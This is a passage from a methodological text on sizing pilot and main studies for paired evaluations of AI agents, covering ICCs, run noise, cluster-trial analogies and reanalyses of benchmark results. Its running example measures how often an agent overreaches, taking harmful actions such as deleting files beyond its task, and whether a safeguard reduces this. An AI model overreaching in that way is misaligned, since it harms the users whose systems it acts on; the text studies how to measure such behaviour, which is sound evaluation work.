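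Reporting a negative estimate of τ² as zero is reasonable, but planning with τ² = 0 is risky because it implies that repeats can replace scenarios without limit. Keeping the pilot's number of repeats and planning with s²_D is safer, and using an upper limit for s²_D is better still. Developers who average estimates from several pilots should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would make the average too high.

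### An apparent convergence that comes from the formula

Using the variance of the observed rates without subtracting the run noise gives estimates that are too high. In the pilot, it would raise version A's ICC from 0.60 to 0.64 and τ² from 0.056 to 0.096. With that value of τ² and ten repeats, the developers would plan for 88 scenarios instead of 57.

This error probably explains a published recommendation on the number of runs. Mustahsan and colleagues report that the ICC stabilises after 8 to 16 runs on easier tasks and about 32 on hard ones. Their formula for the variance between questions uses the question averages without subtracting w₁/r, where w₁ is one version's run noise, so its expected value is too high by that amount. They correctly say that estimates from few runs overstate this variance, and conclude that evaluators need more runs.

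For GPT-4o on Level 1 of GAIA, w₁ is about 0.078. The table compares the published ICCs with the values the uncorrected formula should produce. The last two columns are new calculations and do not appear in the paper.

| Runs per question | Published ICC | ICC predicted from the missing correction | Published ICC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.573 |
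| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.565 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.562 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.564 | 0.561 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.558 |

The missing correction would account for nearly the whole fall. For four of the other five combinations of model and level, the same calculation predicts the two-run ICC to within 0.005. For the fifth, GPT-4o on the 26 Level 3 questions, the calculation predicts 0.48, but the paper reports 0.43.

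Developers can avoid this drift with two repeats, rather than 8 or 32, by subtracting the run noise. More runs still reduce the random error in an ICC.

Zhou and colleagues tested such small pilots directly. They used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the ICC on the other half, and the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems. (The next section describes another held-out test of pilot predictions.)

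### How wrong a pilot can be

In the developers' pilot, the 95% interval for s²_D under the normal approximation is 0.048 to 0.277, so the main study might need from 38 to 218 scenarios. The point estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the distribution of a sample variance is skewed. With 12 scenarios, about 56% of pilots would give an estimate below the true variance.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they plan cluster-randomised trials. In *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2016), Eldridge and colleagues simulated pilots with realistic ICCs and sizes, then used each one to calculate how many clusters the main trial would need. The calculated sample sizes were likely to be too small and very imprecise unless the pilot had many clusters and many participants. They conclude that pilots will usually be too small to estimate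 an ICC well enough for a sample-size calculation.

Trialists don't seem to have responded with larger pilots. *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial* (Simpson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 170 pilots published between 2010 and 2020. The median was four clusters per arm, even among pilots whose investigators intended to estimate an ICC. Investigators most often justified a pilot's size by saying the pilot would inform the sample size of a later trial.

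A study with few clusters gives an imprecise estimate of the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC), even if it has many participants. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2023) reports an ICC of 0.12 for hospitals' adherence to a transfusion policy, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.33, from a trial with 935 participants but only six clusters. The paper lists estimating an ICC among the objectives that are usually infeasible in a pilot.

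Mustahsan and colleagues suggest aiming for a standard error of 0.03 or less on an ICC, but the formula they print would make almost any pilot look precise enough. For version A, it gives 0.011, while Swiger's formula, which Tishkovskaya and colleagues use for clinical trials, gives 0.14. By Swiger's formula, a standard error of 0.03 would require about 230 scenarios with an ICC of 0.6 and four repeats, and about 130 even with unlimited repeats. Few developers will reach that precision in a pilot, but they don't need it, because the sample size depends on τ² and w.

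### A pilot whose ICC did not hold

Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) test in *SCRAPEBENCH* whether AI agents respect websites' rules against scraping, the automated copying of their content. For comparison, they also asked each of a group of people to decide, for each of 15 websites, whether to scrape it. In this human comparison, each person is a cluster, and each decision corresponds to a run.

The pilot by Imperial and colleagues had ten participants and gave an ICC of 0.558. In the full study, the ICC was 0.345 for websites that prohibit scraping, the kind used in the pilot, and 0.238 for websites that don't. They suggest that participants in the full study thought more about each website than those in the pilot. However, sampling error alone could explain the fall to 0.345. A normal-theory interval for ten people with 15 decisions each runs from about 0.35 to 0.82, and the later estimate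 also has some error.

Overestimating the ICC should have led the team to plan for more participants than it needed. The team chose 30 per condition because its simulation gave 95.2% power to detect compliance rates of 52%, 62% and 72% under three prompts. But that figure is close to the result of simulating correlated decisions and then testing them as if they were independent. Such a test would find a difference about 71% of the time even if the three prompts had identical effects. A valid test would have had about 45% power at the pilot's ICC.

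The final analysis appears to have the same problem of ignoring the ICC, which makes estimating it in a pilot of little use. The published chi-squared statistic of 24.19 for compliance matches a calculation that treats the 1,350 decisions as independent. Dividing it by the study's design effect of 5.69 reduces it to 4.25 and raises the p-value from below 0.001 to about 0.12.

### Planning with an uncertain variance

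A common safeguard is to replace the pilot's estimate with an upper confidence limit. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* (Teare, Dimairo and colleagues, 2014) examines inflating pilot estimates in this way, so that the main trial has the required power with a chosen level of confidence. For the developers, the 80% upper limit is s²_D × 11/6.99, where 11 is the degrees of freedom (the number of pilot scenarios minus one) and 6.99 is the 20th percentile of the corresponding chi-squared distribution. This limit is 0.151, which raises the required number of scenarios from 76 to 119.

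Lewis and Julious (2021), in *Sample sizes for cluster-randomised trials with continuous outcomes*, consider it wasteful to plan with an upper confidence limit for the ICC, and instead average the sample size over the ICC's plausible values. In one of their examples, a pilot of eight clusters with 20 participants each gives an ICC of 0.05, which alone implies 50 clusters for the main trial. Averaging raises this to between 54 and 70, depending on how they calculate the uncertainty in the ICC, while using the upper 95% limit raises it to between 116 and 200.

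The next table applies both approaches to the developers' s²_D for a 10-point change with four repeats. The last column represents the uncertainty in the pilot's variance as a probability distribution.

| Planning rule | Variance used | Scenarios | Chance that the design has at least 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own estimate | 0.096 | 76 | 45% |
| Average over plausible values | 0.117 | 93 | 63% |
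| 80% upper limit | 0.151 | 119 | 80% |
| 95% upper limit | 0.231 | 182 | 95% |

If the variance were 0.151, the design with 76 scenarios would have about 61% power. The 80% limit seems a reasonable default for a study that the developers can run only once. If they can add scenarios later, they can start with fewer. For a main study with a different number of repeats, they should first subtract w/r from the upper limit, which gives a τ² of 0.111, and then apply the formula. At ten repeats, the formula gives 100 scenarios.

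All these limits assume roughly normal differences. In the pilot, seven of the 12 differences are zero and two are large, so the uncertainty is probably greater than the table shows.

### Borrowing from earlier studies

Simpson and colleagues repeat the advice that a pilot should not be the only source of an ICC for the main trial. Planners of medical trials can consult catalogues of ICCs from earlier trials. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* (Stuart, Becque and colleagues, 2020) collected ICCs for 55 outcomes from 17 primary-care trials and found a median of 0.016. It excluded feasibility studies because their ICCs might be unreliable.

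Planners have to check which scale a catalogue of ICCs uses. Stuart and colleagues calculate ICCs for yes/no outcomes on a logistic scale, but the formulas here need ICCs on the 0/1 scale. For a behaviour that occurs in about 7% of runs, an ICC of 0.23 on the logistic scale would correspond to less than 0.1 on the 0/1 scale.

Tishkovskaya and colleagues combine earlier ICC estimates in a Bayesian model. Their feasibility trial had 413 participants but only 12 clusters, too few to estimate the ICC reliably. Eight members of the trial team therefore rated the relevance of each ICC in the stroke-trial collection described in the first section, which includes the ICC from their own trial. The model gave less weight to the less relevant values. The resulting distribution gave a sample size of 450 to 480 participants, compared with 500 to 600 from the conventional approach.

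Agent developers could treat ICCs from capability benchmarks in the same way, with low relevance weights. But a catalogue of ICCs contains no information about τ², so it can't replace a paired pilot. A team that tests safeguards regularly could build its own catalogue by recording τ² and w after every paired evaluation. Even estimates from five or six past safeguards would show whether a pilot's estimate is unusual.

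### More scenarios or more repeats in the pilot

The developers could have divided their pilot's 48 runs of each version in other ways. The table shows the expected standard errors of the estimates under the normal approximation, assuming true values of 0.056 for τ², 0.160 for w and 0.6 for the ICC.

| Pilot layout | Standard error of τ² | Standard error of one version's ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 24 scenarios × 2 runs | 0.043 | 0.13 |
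| 16 scenarios × 3 runs | 0.041 | 0.13 |
| 12 scenarios × 4 runs | 0.041 | 0.14 |
| 6 scenarios × 8 runs | 0.048 | 0.18 |

For a fixed total number of runs, two, three or four repeats per scenario should in theory estimate τ² about equally well. None of these layouts gives a precise estimate, because the standard error is more than half as large as τ².

A pilot with more scenarios is also more likely to include some that the safeguard affects. Suppose the safeguard affects only 10% of scenarios, like the narrowly effective one in the first section. A pilot with six scenarios would miss all of the affected ones 53% of the time, compared with 28% for 12 scenarios and 8% for 24. A pilot that misses them will give an estimate of τ² close to zero, and more repeats of the same scenarios cannot correct that.

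Trial results also favour having more clusters in the pilot. In Lewis and Julious's examples, using their most cautious method, a pilot of eight clusters with ten participants each leads to a main trial of 78 clusters, while a pilot of four clusters with 40 participants each leads to one of 92 clusters, despite having twice as many participants in total.

A larger pilot can also save more than it costs if the developers plan with the upper limit. With 24 pilot scenarios and the same s²_D of 0.096, planning with the 80% limit would require 101 scenarios for the main study instead of 119. At $20 per scenario and $2 per run, the 12 extra pilot scenarios with four repeats would cost $432, and the main study would cost $648 less.

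*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* cites a common rule of 12 participants per group for pilots. The rule is based on how precisely 12 participants can estimate the variance of an outcome, not on power. In a paired evaluation, the corresponding unit is the scenario, so the rule implies a minimum of 12 scenarios. A minimum of 24 is better if the developers can run that many.

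The pilot scenarios should also vary in the same way as those in the main study. Twelve scenarios from one template, for example, would give an estimate of τ² that leaves out the variance between families. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends that pilots cover the factors that vary in deployment, but cautions that the results depend on which prompts and judges the pilot includes.

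### The target change should not come from the pilot

In the pilot, version B overreached 14.6 percentage points less often than version A. If the developers planned their main study to detect a change this large, they would need only 36 scenarios instead of 76. But that study would have about 49% power if the true change were 10 points.

The 95% interval for the pilot's change runs from −5 to 34 points, so the result is compatible with the safeguard having no effect. Teams are also more likely to follow up a pilot that measured a large improvement, and such improvements tend to be partly luck. Hemming and colleagues' pilot tutorial lists preliminary estimates of effect size among the objectives pilots usually can't meet, and Simpson and colleagues state that pilots should not test whether a treatment works.

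The developers should instead plan for the smallest change that would affect their decision. If they would release the safeguard for a 10-point reduction in overreach, they should plan for 10 points whatever reduction the pilot shows. If they would also release it for a 5-point reduction, they would need 302 scenarios at four repeats, based on the same variance estimate.

Even the pilot's overreach rates are imprecise. Version A's measured rate of 31% has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is consistent with the developers' earlier belief that the rate is 20%.

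### Recalculating the sample size during the main study

Lewis and Julious mention that an internal pilot, in which the early part of the main study serves as the pilot, could give a better estimate of the ICC, although it isn't feasible in every trial. An internal pilot is easier with agents than with hospitals, because developers can write more scenarios after seeing the first results.

For example, the developers could plan for at least 76 scenarios and at most 150, and recalculate s²_D after the first 40. By then its relative standard error is about 23%, compared with 43% after 12 scenarios. If s²_D turned out to be 0.12, they would increase the total to 95.

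The recalculation should use only the variance. A script can print s²_D without showing the two rates or the average change, so nobody bases the new sample size on how well the safeguard is doing. Recalculating this way usually has little effect on the false-positive rate when the first batch is reasonably large. The developers should write down the timing, the formula and the maximum sample size before the first run, and should not reduce the original minimum.

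If the developers test for a change at the halfway point and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, and declare success if either test is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%.

### When pilot data may count towards the result

The developers can include pilot runs in the main analysis if they decided to do so beforehand and if both versions of the agent, the tools, the scenarios and the scoring rule are the same as in the pilot. Pilot runs from a month earlier may not qualify if the provider has since updated the model.

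The developers also have to exclude the pilot data from the analysis if their decision to continue depended on the measured effect. Suppose the safeguard has no average effect, and the developers continue only when their 12-scenario pilot shows an improvement. If they then pool those 12 scenarios with 64 new ones, the chance of falsely declaring an improvement rises from 2.5% to about 4.2%.

Running the same 12 scenarios again doesn't fully solve this. New runs replace the run noise, but the set still includes any scenario on which the safeguard happened to work well. In the worked pilot, differences between scenarios in how well the safeguard works account for about 58% of s²_D.

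Developers often also use a pilot to improve the safeguard. If they study scenario 9, where both versions overreached every time, and change version B until it passes, they can no longer use that scenario to measure how the safeguard performs on new cases. It belongs in the regression suite, and the main study needs a new scenario in its place. Dropping the scenarios on which neither version overreached would also distort the result. Without the five such scenarios among the pilot's 12, the measured improvement would rise from 14.6 points to 25.

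## What archived benchmark results show

The developers' pilot left the effect variance uncertain several-fold, and they have no past safeguards to compare it with. Public benchmarks are a partial substitute. Many include a result for every model on every question, so a researcher can treat any two models as versions A and B and calculate how their difference varies. Two recent reanalyses compare models this way, and a third uses similar results to predict how much a single model's score will vary. All three cover capability benchmarks, not overreach or refusals.

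### Run noise and effect variance across many pairs of models

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares all pairs of models on a range of benchmarks, using millions of results on individual questions. It splits the uncertainty of each paired difference into "prediction noise" and "data noise", which are the standard errors √(w/n) and √(τ²/n) in the notation used here.

The next table illustrates the split with Wang's figures for two models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The last column, which is a new calculation, gives the minimum detectable change at 80% power, equal to 2.80 times the standard error.

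| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 5.5 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

Pairing alone or averaging alone removes less than a third of the standard error. Using both removes most of it, because each reduces noise that the other leaves. The last two rows imply that w is between 3 and 15 times τ².

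Wang also finds that the total variance of a paired difference, τ² + w, is usually close to p(1 − p) when the two models have similar accuracy p. By the earlier formula, the total is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρκ), so Wang's rule implies that the ICC multiplied by κ is about 0.5. The developers assumed 0.4. Applying the rule to version A's overreach rate of 20% gives a variance of 0.16 and a requirement of 126 scenarios at one run per version, compared with 121 in the developers' plan.

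The split between τ² and w is less predictable. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variance is data noise at a sampling temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changes. Wang's rule can therefore help to plan an evaluation with one run per scenario, but not to decide how many repeats are worthwhile.

### When two versions are neighbouring checkpoints

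Repeats helped most when Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training). On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise. Squaring that ratio gives τ²/w ≈ 1/36.

With one run per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A τ²/w of 1/36 would predict about 3.6. (Strictly, these were not repeats of one version, because the model was still training between checkpoints.)

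The next table compares this case with the developers' plan and the two invented safeguards from the first section. Each entry is the minimum detectable change as a percentage of its value at one run per version, with the number of scenarios fixed.

| Comparison | w/τ² | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 36 repeats | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard cures only the three worst scenarios | 1.8 | 70% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
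| Developers' plan | 4.3 | 59% | 52% | 46% | 43% |
| Safeguard halves every propensity | 7.5 | 54% | 45% | 38% | 34% |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | 36 | 47% | 35% | 23% | 16% |

Five repeats help in every row. Going from ten repeats to 36 lowers the minimum detectable change by only 4 percentage points for the narrow safeguard, but by 12 for the checkpoints. If the developers' two versions were as similar as these checkpoints, the cheapest number of repeats at $2 per run would be about 13 for a $20 scenario and 42 for a $200 one, compared with 4.6 and 14.7 in their own plan.

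The paper's companion site, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives typical standard errors for its training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the total paired standard error is 1.9 points, while data noise alone would give 0.22. On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, the total is 1.5 and data noise alone would give 0.25. These figures imply a w/τ² of about 74 for Verified and 35 for Pro, so the ratio of 36 is only a rough guide even for checkpoints.

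The same figures imply an ICC of about 0.67 for a single model and a κ of 0.98 to 0.99. A single model's results vary between tasks as much as they did in the repeated-run experiments, but nearly all of that variation cancels out in a comparison of two checkpoints on the same tasks.

### Does a safeguard resemble a neighbouring checkpoint?

Although a safeguard and a new checkpoint are both changes to an existing agent, the checkpoint figures may be a poor guide for safeguards, which are supposed to change behaviour on particular scenarios. On SWE-bench Verified, the true change between checkpoints had a standard deviation of about 5 points across tasks. In the first section's invented example, version A never overreached on 12 of its 30 scenarios, so a 10-point fall in the average overreach rate has to come from the other 18. Even if all 18 fell by the same amount, the standard deviation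 of the change would be 8 points and w/τ² about 16.5.

Real safeguards are unlikely to work that evenly. The standard deviation is 14 points for the safeguard that halves every propensity and 30 points for the narrow one. The developers' rough pilot estimate of w/τ² was 2.9.

Comparisons between two different models are a better guide for the overreach test. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Wang finds that data noise between different fully trained models is typically less than half of prediction noise. This corresponds to a w/τ² above 4, close to the 4.3 in the developers' plan. The match is partly a coincidence, because models differ in what they can solve, whereas a safeguard changes what an agent is willing to do.

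The refusal test may be closer to the checkpoint case. If κ were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the developers would need 47 scenarios instead of 90, with five repeats of each. But if they built only 47 and κ turned out to be 0.8, power would be about 56%. They should plan with a κ of 0.99 only if a pilot that includes the refusal rate supports it.

Wang's measurements come only from benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong, and the paper leaves open whether they apply to other evaluations. The measurements also don't correct for related questions. According to the companion site, SWE-bench may need such a correction, which would widen its intervals.

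The paper tests the correction that subtracts w/r from the variance of the observed differences to estimate τ² in a pilot. Wang drew five of about 1,000 recorded answers to each MATH-500 question and estimated τ² with and without the subtraction. Without it, the estimate was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The correction matters most when τ² is small compared with w, which is also when a planner is most tempted to add repeats.

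### When averaging misleads

Wang recommends averaging over repeated runs for most controlled experiments but gives three examples in which the average is a poor guide. In the first, one model answers every question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. If each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both will get nearly everything right and the 30-point difference disappears. This hardly applies to overreach, because taking a majority vote doesn't undo harmful actions such as deleting a file.

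In the second example, one model has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, but the first can eventually solve every question by trying again, if there is a reliable way to check answers. With overreach, repeated runs can do harm instead. Suppose two agents both have an overreach rate of 10%. If one overreaches in 10% of runs on every scenario, it will eventually overreach on all of them. If the other always overreaches on a tenth of scenarios, it never overreaches on the others, however often it runs.

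In the third example, two models have accuracies of 60% and 61% on every question. With enough repeats, this difference becomes statistically significant, as would any difference that is the same on every question. Wang concludes that evaluators need a separate standard for the minimum effect size.

### Neighbours on a leaderboard

Kotawala, whose paper warned about halved sample sizes in calculator output, also measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed on real leaderboards. He compared every pair of five small open models on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, depending on how strongly the two models' results were correlated.

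His median agrees well with Wang's rule, which implies a factor of about 2, even though the two papers use different models and mostly different benchmarks. Halving the unpaired sample size therefore seems a reasonable first guess for capability benchmarks. For the developers' overreach test, the factor was 1.6.

Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less and none of the 23 with a gap above 5 points.

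A gap can be significant but unresolved, because significance requires 1.96 standard errors and resolution requires 2.80. On the HellaSwag benchmark, for example, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. Kotawala's formula requires 20,255 questions for a gap of that size. He points out that for a single pair of models, the criterion is only a rescaled p-value. It becomes more useful when it accounts for other features of the data, such as groups of related questions.

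He examined such groups on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Of the nine adjacent pairs among the top ten models, four were unresolved when he treated the questions as independent, and six when he treated each subject as a cluster. The table shows five of the nine pairs.

| Ranks | Gap in points | Correlation between the models' results | Correlation of differences within a subject | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with subjects as clusters |
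|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | −0.0003 | 778 | 778 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.0010 | 13,086 | 24,632 |

The gap between the models ranked 4 and 5 is by far the largest, but clustering by subject raises the required sample size for that pair more than thirtyfold. The gap varies by subject, and each subject contributes about 859 questions, so even a correlation of 0.036 within subjects gives a design effect of 31.5. With ten scenarios per template, the same correlation would raise the required sample size by only a third.

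In four of the nine pairs, the two models' results correlate at 0.90 or more, and the names suggest that most of these pairs are two variants of the same model. The correlation of differences within a subject is practically zero for all four, compared with 0.003 to 0.036 for the four pairs whose results correlate at 0.45 to 0.58. A change that hardly affects an agent is therefore unlikely to affect some scenario families much more than others, but a safeguard aimed at one kind of overreach might well do so.

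Two comparisons become unresolved with clustering, but only the one between ranks 5 and 6 loses statistical significance. Its p-value rises from below 0.001 to about 0.12. The difference between ranks 4 and 5 remains significant, with a p-value of about 0.01.

The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how the questions are clustered. Splitting each subject in two leaves five pairs unresolved, and grouping the questions by difficulty leaves all nine unresolved. But treating subjects as clusters makes sense only for claims about subjects beyond these 14. Difficulty levels are even less like a random sample than subjects are, so the count of nine is probably too high.

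Kotawala checked his sample sizes by drawing random subsets of the required size from three of the 40 comparisons, and found 80% to 83% power. The subsets came from the same results that had supplied the variances, so the check supports the formula but doesn't show that a planner could have predicted those variances.

### A prediction checked on held-out data

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimates variances from one part of the data and checks the resulting predictions on another. The main test uses GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small mathematics model answered every problem many times, and each simulated evaluation scored 100 problems with 16 attempts each.

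Qiu's ρ measures how similar the scores are for different problems from one template, which correspond to different scenarios in one family, whereas the ICC in the earlier sections measures similarity between repeats of one scenario. A pilot on 15 of the original questions gave an estimate of 0.74 for ρ. The next table gives the results for 100 problems spread over different numbers of templates. The ratios compare each design's standard deviation with that of the design with 100 templates, and the last column shows how often a 95% interval that ignores the templates contained the true score.

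| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ratio by the textbook formula | Ratio by Qiu's corrected formula | Ratio measured on held-out questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | – | – | – | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 51% |

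The predictions are medians over 20 random divisions of the questions. A single division could be wrong by −13% to +16%.

With ρ = 0.74, going from five to ten variants of each template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The textbook ratio for ten templates is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, well below the measured 3.52. The difference arises because the 100-template design used a large share of the available templates, including 30 of the 40 at one difficulty level. At that level, as with a fixed bank of scenarios, the finite-population correction multiplies the between-template variance by 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. This makes the 100-template score more stable than the textbook formula assumes, so the other designs look worse by comparison.

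Qiu estimates the average over the available pool of templates. The correction does not apply to claims about templates in general, for which Qiu recommends widening the usual interval by 2.8 instead of 3.5. On the held-out questions, widening by the pilot's textbook factor restored coverage for the ten-template design to 93%. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated set, a common alternative that needs no pilot, reached only 85% because ten templates are too few to show how templates differ.

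Even with a wider interval, coverage for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, was only 76% with ten templates. The correction may also fail for developers who report the chance of at least one overreach in several runs, which is the same kind of measure.

### Earlier results as a free pilot

Qiu studied SWE-bench Verified using only existing results. The families are the 12 software repositories that the tasks come from, and the pilot consists of public results from ten earlier submissions. The pilot gave a ρ of 0.037 between tasks from the same repository. Qiu then predicted how much more a 40-task score would vary if the tasks came from fewer repositories, and tested the predictions on 119 other submissions. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the score was predicted to vary 1.27 times as much as with 40 randomly drawn tasks, and it varied 1.25 times as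 much. Those 40 tasks gave about the same precision as 26 randomly drawn ones.

The predicted ratios needed the finite-population correction here too. Without it, they were 25% to 35% too high, because few repositories have enough tasks and each design used a large share of them.

Qiu's pilot-size results show how many source questions or earlier submissions a prediction needs. The errors are relative to the measured ratio.

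| Pilot | Median ρ | Median error | Range of 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 6 questions | 0.67 | −6% | −38% to +20% |
| GSM-Symbolic, 9 questions | 0.70 | −5% | −26% to +11% |
| GSM-Symbolic, 15 questions | 0.74 | −2% | −11% to +16% |
| GSM-Symbolic, 24 questions | 0.78 | +4% | −12% to +13% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 3 submissions | 0.035 | −1% | −11% to +13% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 5 submissions | 0.040 | +2% | −9% to +26% |
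| SWE-bench Verified, 10 submissions | 0.037 | +2% | −7% to +18% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 20 submissions | 0.038 | +2% | −5% to +10% |

(The GSM-Symbolic rows are for ten templates with ten variants each, and the SWE-bench rows for two repositories with 20 tasks each.)

Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for a new pilot. This is less pessimistic than the advice from medical trials, partly because the errors here are in a ratio of standard deviations rather than in a sample size. A 16% error in a standard deviation would become a 35% error in a sample size. Three submissions are enough on SWE-bench because each covers all 500 tasks, and the pilot and held-out submissions are run on the same tasks.

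The SWE-bench predictions are for a typical submission. Across submissions, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, and Qiu cautions that a value estimated for one model may not suit another. The range is wider across types of family. Given the average family size, Miller's standard errors imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between DROP questions on the same passage, about 0.3 for a set of mathematics questions translated into ten languages, and about 0.1 for another reading test. A planner therefore can't guess the value just from knowing that scenarios share a source.

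A new pilot can use more model calls than it saves. Qiu's GSM-Symbolic pilot needed 2,560 calls, while a 100-problem evaluation needs 1,600, so the pilot reduces the total only if several evaluations use its result. For SWE-bench, Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page already offers 67,000 results, one for each combination of 134 systems and 500 tasks. With only one result per combination, they give the sum τ² + w for any two systems, but not τ² and w separately.

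Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The flaws matter less for planning sample sizes than for ranking agents, although tasks that no agent can pass make both τ² and w smaller. On Wang's companion site, 20% of the tasks were not solved by any of the 150 models.

### Keeping pilot and test data apart

Qiu's first analysis randomly divided the templates within each difficulty level between the pilot and the held-out data. But GSM-Symbolic has up to three templates for each original question, one per level, so most of the pilot's questions reappeared in the held-out data at another level. Qiu repeated the analysis, this time keeping all templates of a question together. The results for average scores hardly changed, but coverage for pass@16 with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. The new pilot had fewer distinct questions, which may explain part of that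 fall.

The same rule applies to developers who use a pilot to improve their safeguard. They need to hold back whole templates for the main study, because a new scenario from a template they have already worked on is not a fair test, even if its files and wording differ.

A good fit between predicted and measured variation doesn't prove that scenarios share a source. Qiu showed this with MATH-500 by treating each combination of subject and difficulty level as a family. The formula predicted a ratio of 3.14, and the measured ratio was 2.87. But the extra variation came from drawing a different mix of subjects and levels each time, and it disappeared when every draw had the same mix. If the developers want set proportions of scenarios about files, email and payments, they should fix those proportions before estimating the correlation within templates.

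### From single scores to paired changes

Qiu's study concerns the score of one model, so the developers cannot use 0.74 to plan a comparison. Two variants of a template may both be hard for version A and equally hard for version B, and their similarity then cancels when the versions are compared. The developers need the correlation between the *changes* in score from A to B on scenarios from the same template. If half of τ² lies between templates, as in the earlier example, that correlation is 0.09 with one run per version and 0.39 with 16. It rises with the number of runs because averaging over them reduces the run noise that lowers the correlation.

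Kotawala's correlations of differences within an MMLU-Pro subject are the closest published equivalent to the correlation within a template, but questions in a subject have much less in common than scenarios from the same template. The developers can estimate the correlation for their own templates from a pilot with at least two scenarios per template.

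## Simulation evidence on few scenarios and rare behaviour

The sample-size formulas assume that the measured change is normally distributed and that its standard error is known. Both assumptions work well with several hundred scenarios and a behaviour that occurs in 20% of runs. They fail with fewer than a few dozen scenarios, and they can fail even with hundreds if the behaviour occurs in only a few per cent of runs.

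### Normal intervals in small samples

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies an interval of the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated how often such intervals contain the true value (their coverage). They drew 100 success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions). With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller data sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow.

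The problem is clearest when rates are near zero. If an agent runs once on each of 30 scenarios and never overreaches, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for a single rate. The Wilson interval, which calculates the variance from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, gives 0% to 11.4% here. A Bayesian interval based on a prior in which all rates are equally likely gives 0.1% to 11.2%.

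In another of their experiments, which resembles repeated runs, each task had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The median ICC implied by their settings is 0.59, close to the values measured for agents. Miller's clustered standard error still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

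In the paired experiment, all the non-Bayesian intervals contained the true difference too rarely when samples were small. But when the two models had equal rates, the paired normal interval and the Bayesian interval had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval's advantage appeared as the true difference grew, so it matters more for the error bar around a real change than for the false-positive rate.

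These comparisons favour the Bayesian methods because the main experiments drew the true rates from the same distribution the methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals for a single rate became too wide in small samples, though the clustered model stayed close to its nominal coverage. Their paired model accepts only one result per question from each version, so the developers would have to extend it to use repeated runs.

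### Error bars from a few scenarios

The standard error of the measured change is calculated from the spread of the n scenario differences. If n is small, that spread is sometimes far too low by chance, and an ordinary difference then looks significant. The t distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger value.

The next table shows the false-positive rates without that correction, assuming normally distributed differences and no true average change. The last column approximates the rate for a bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios and takes the middle 95% of the results.

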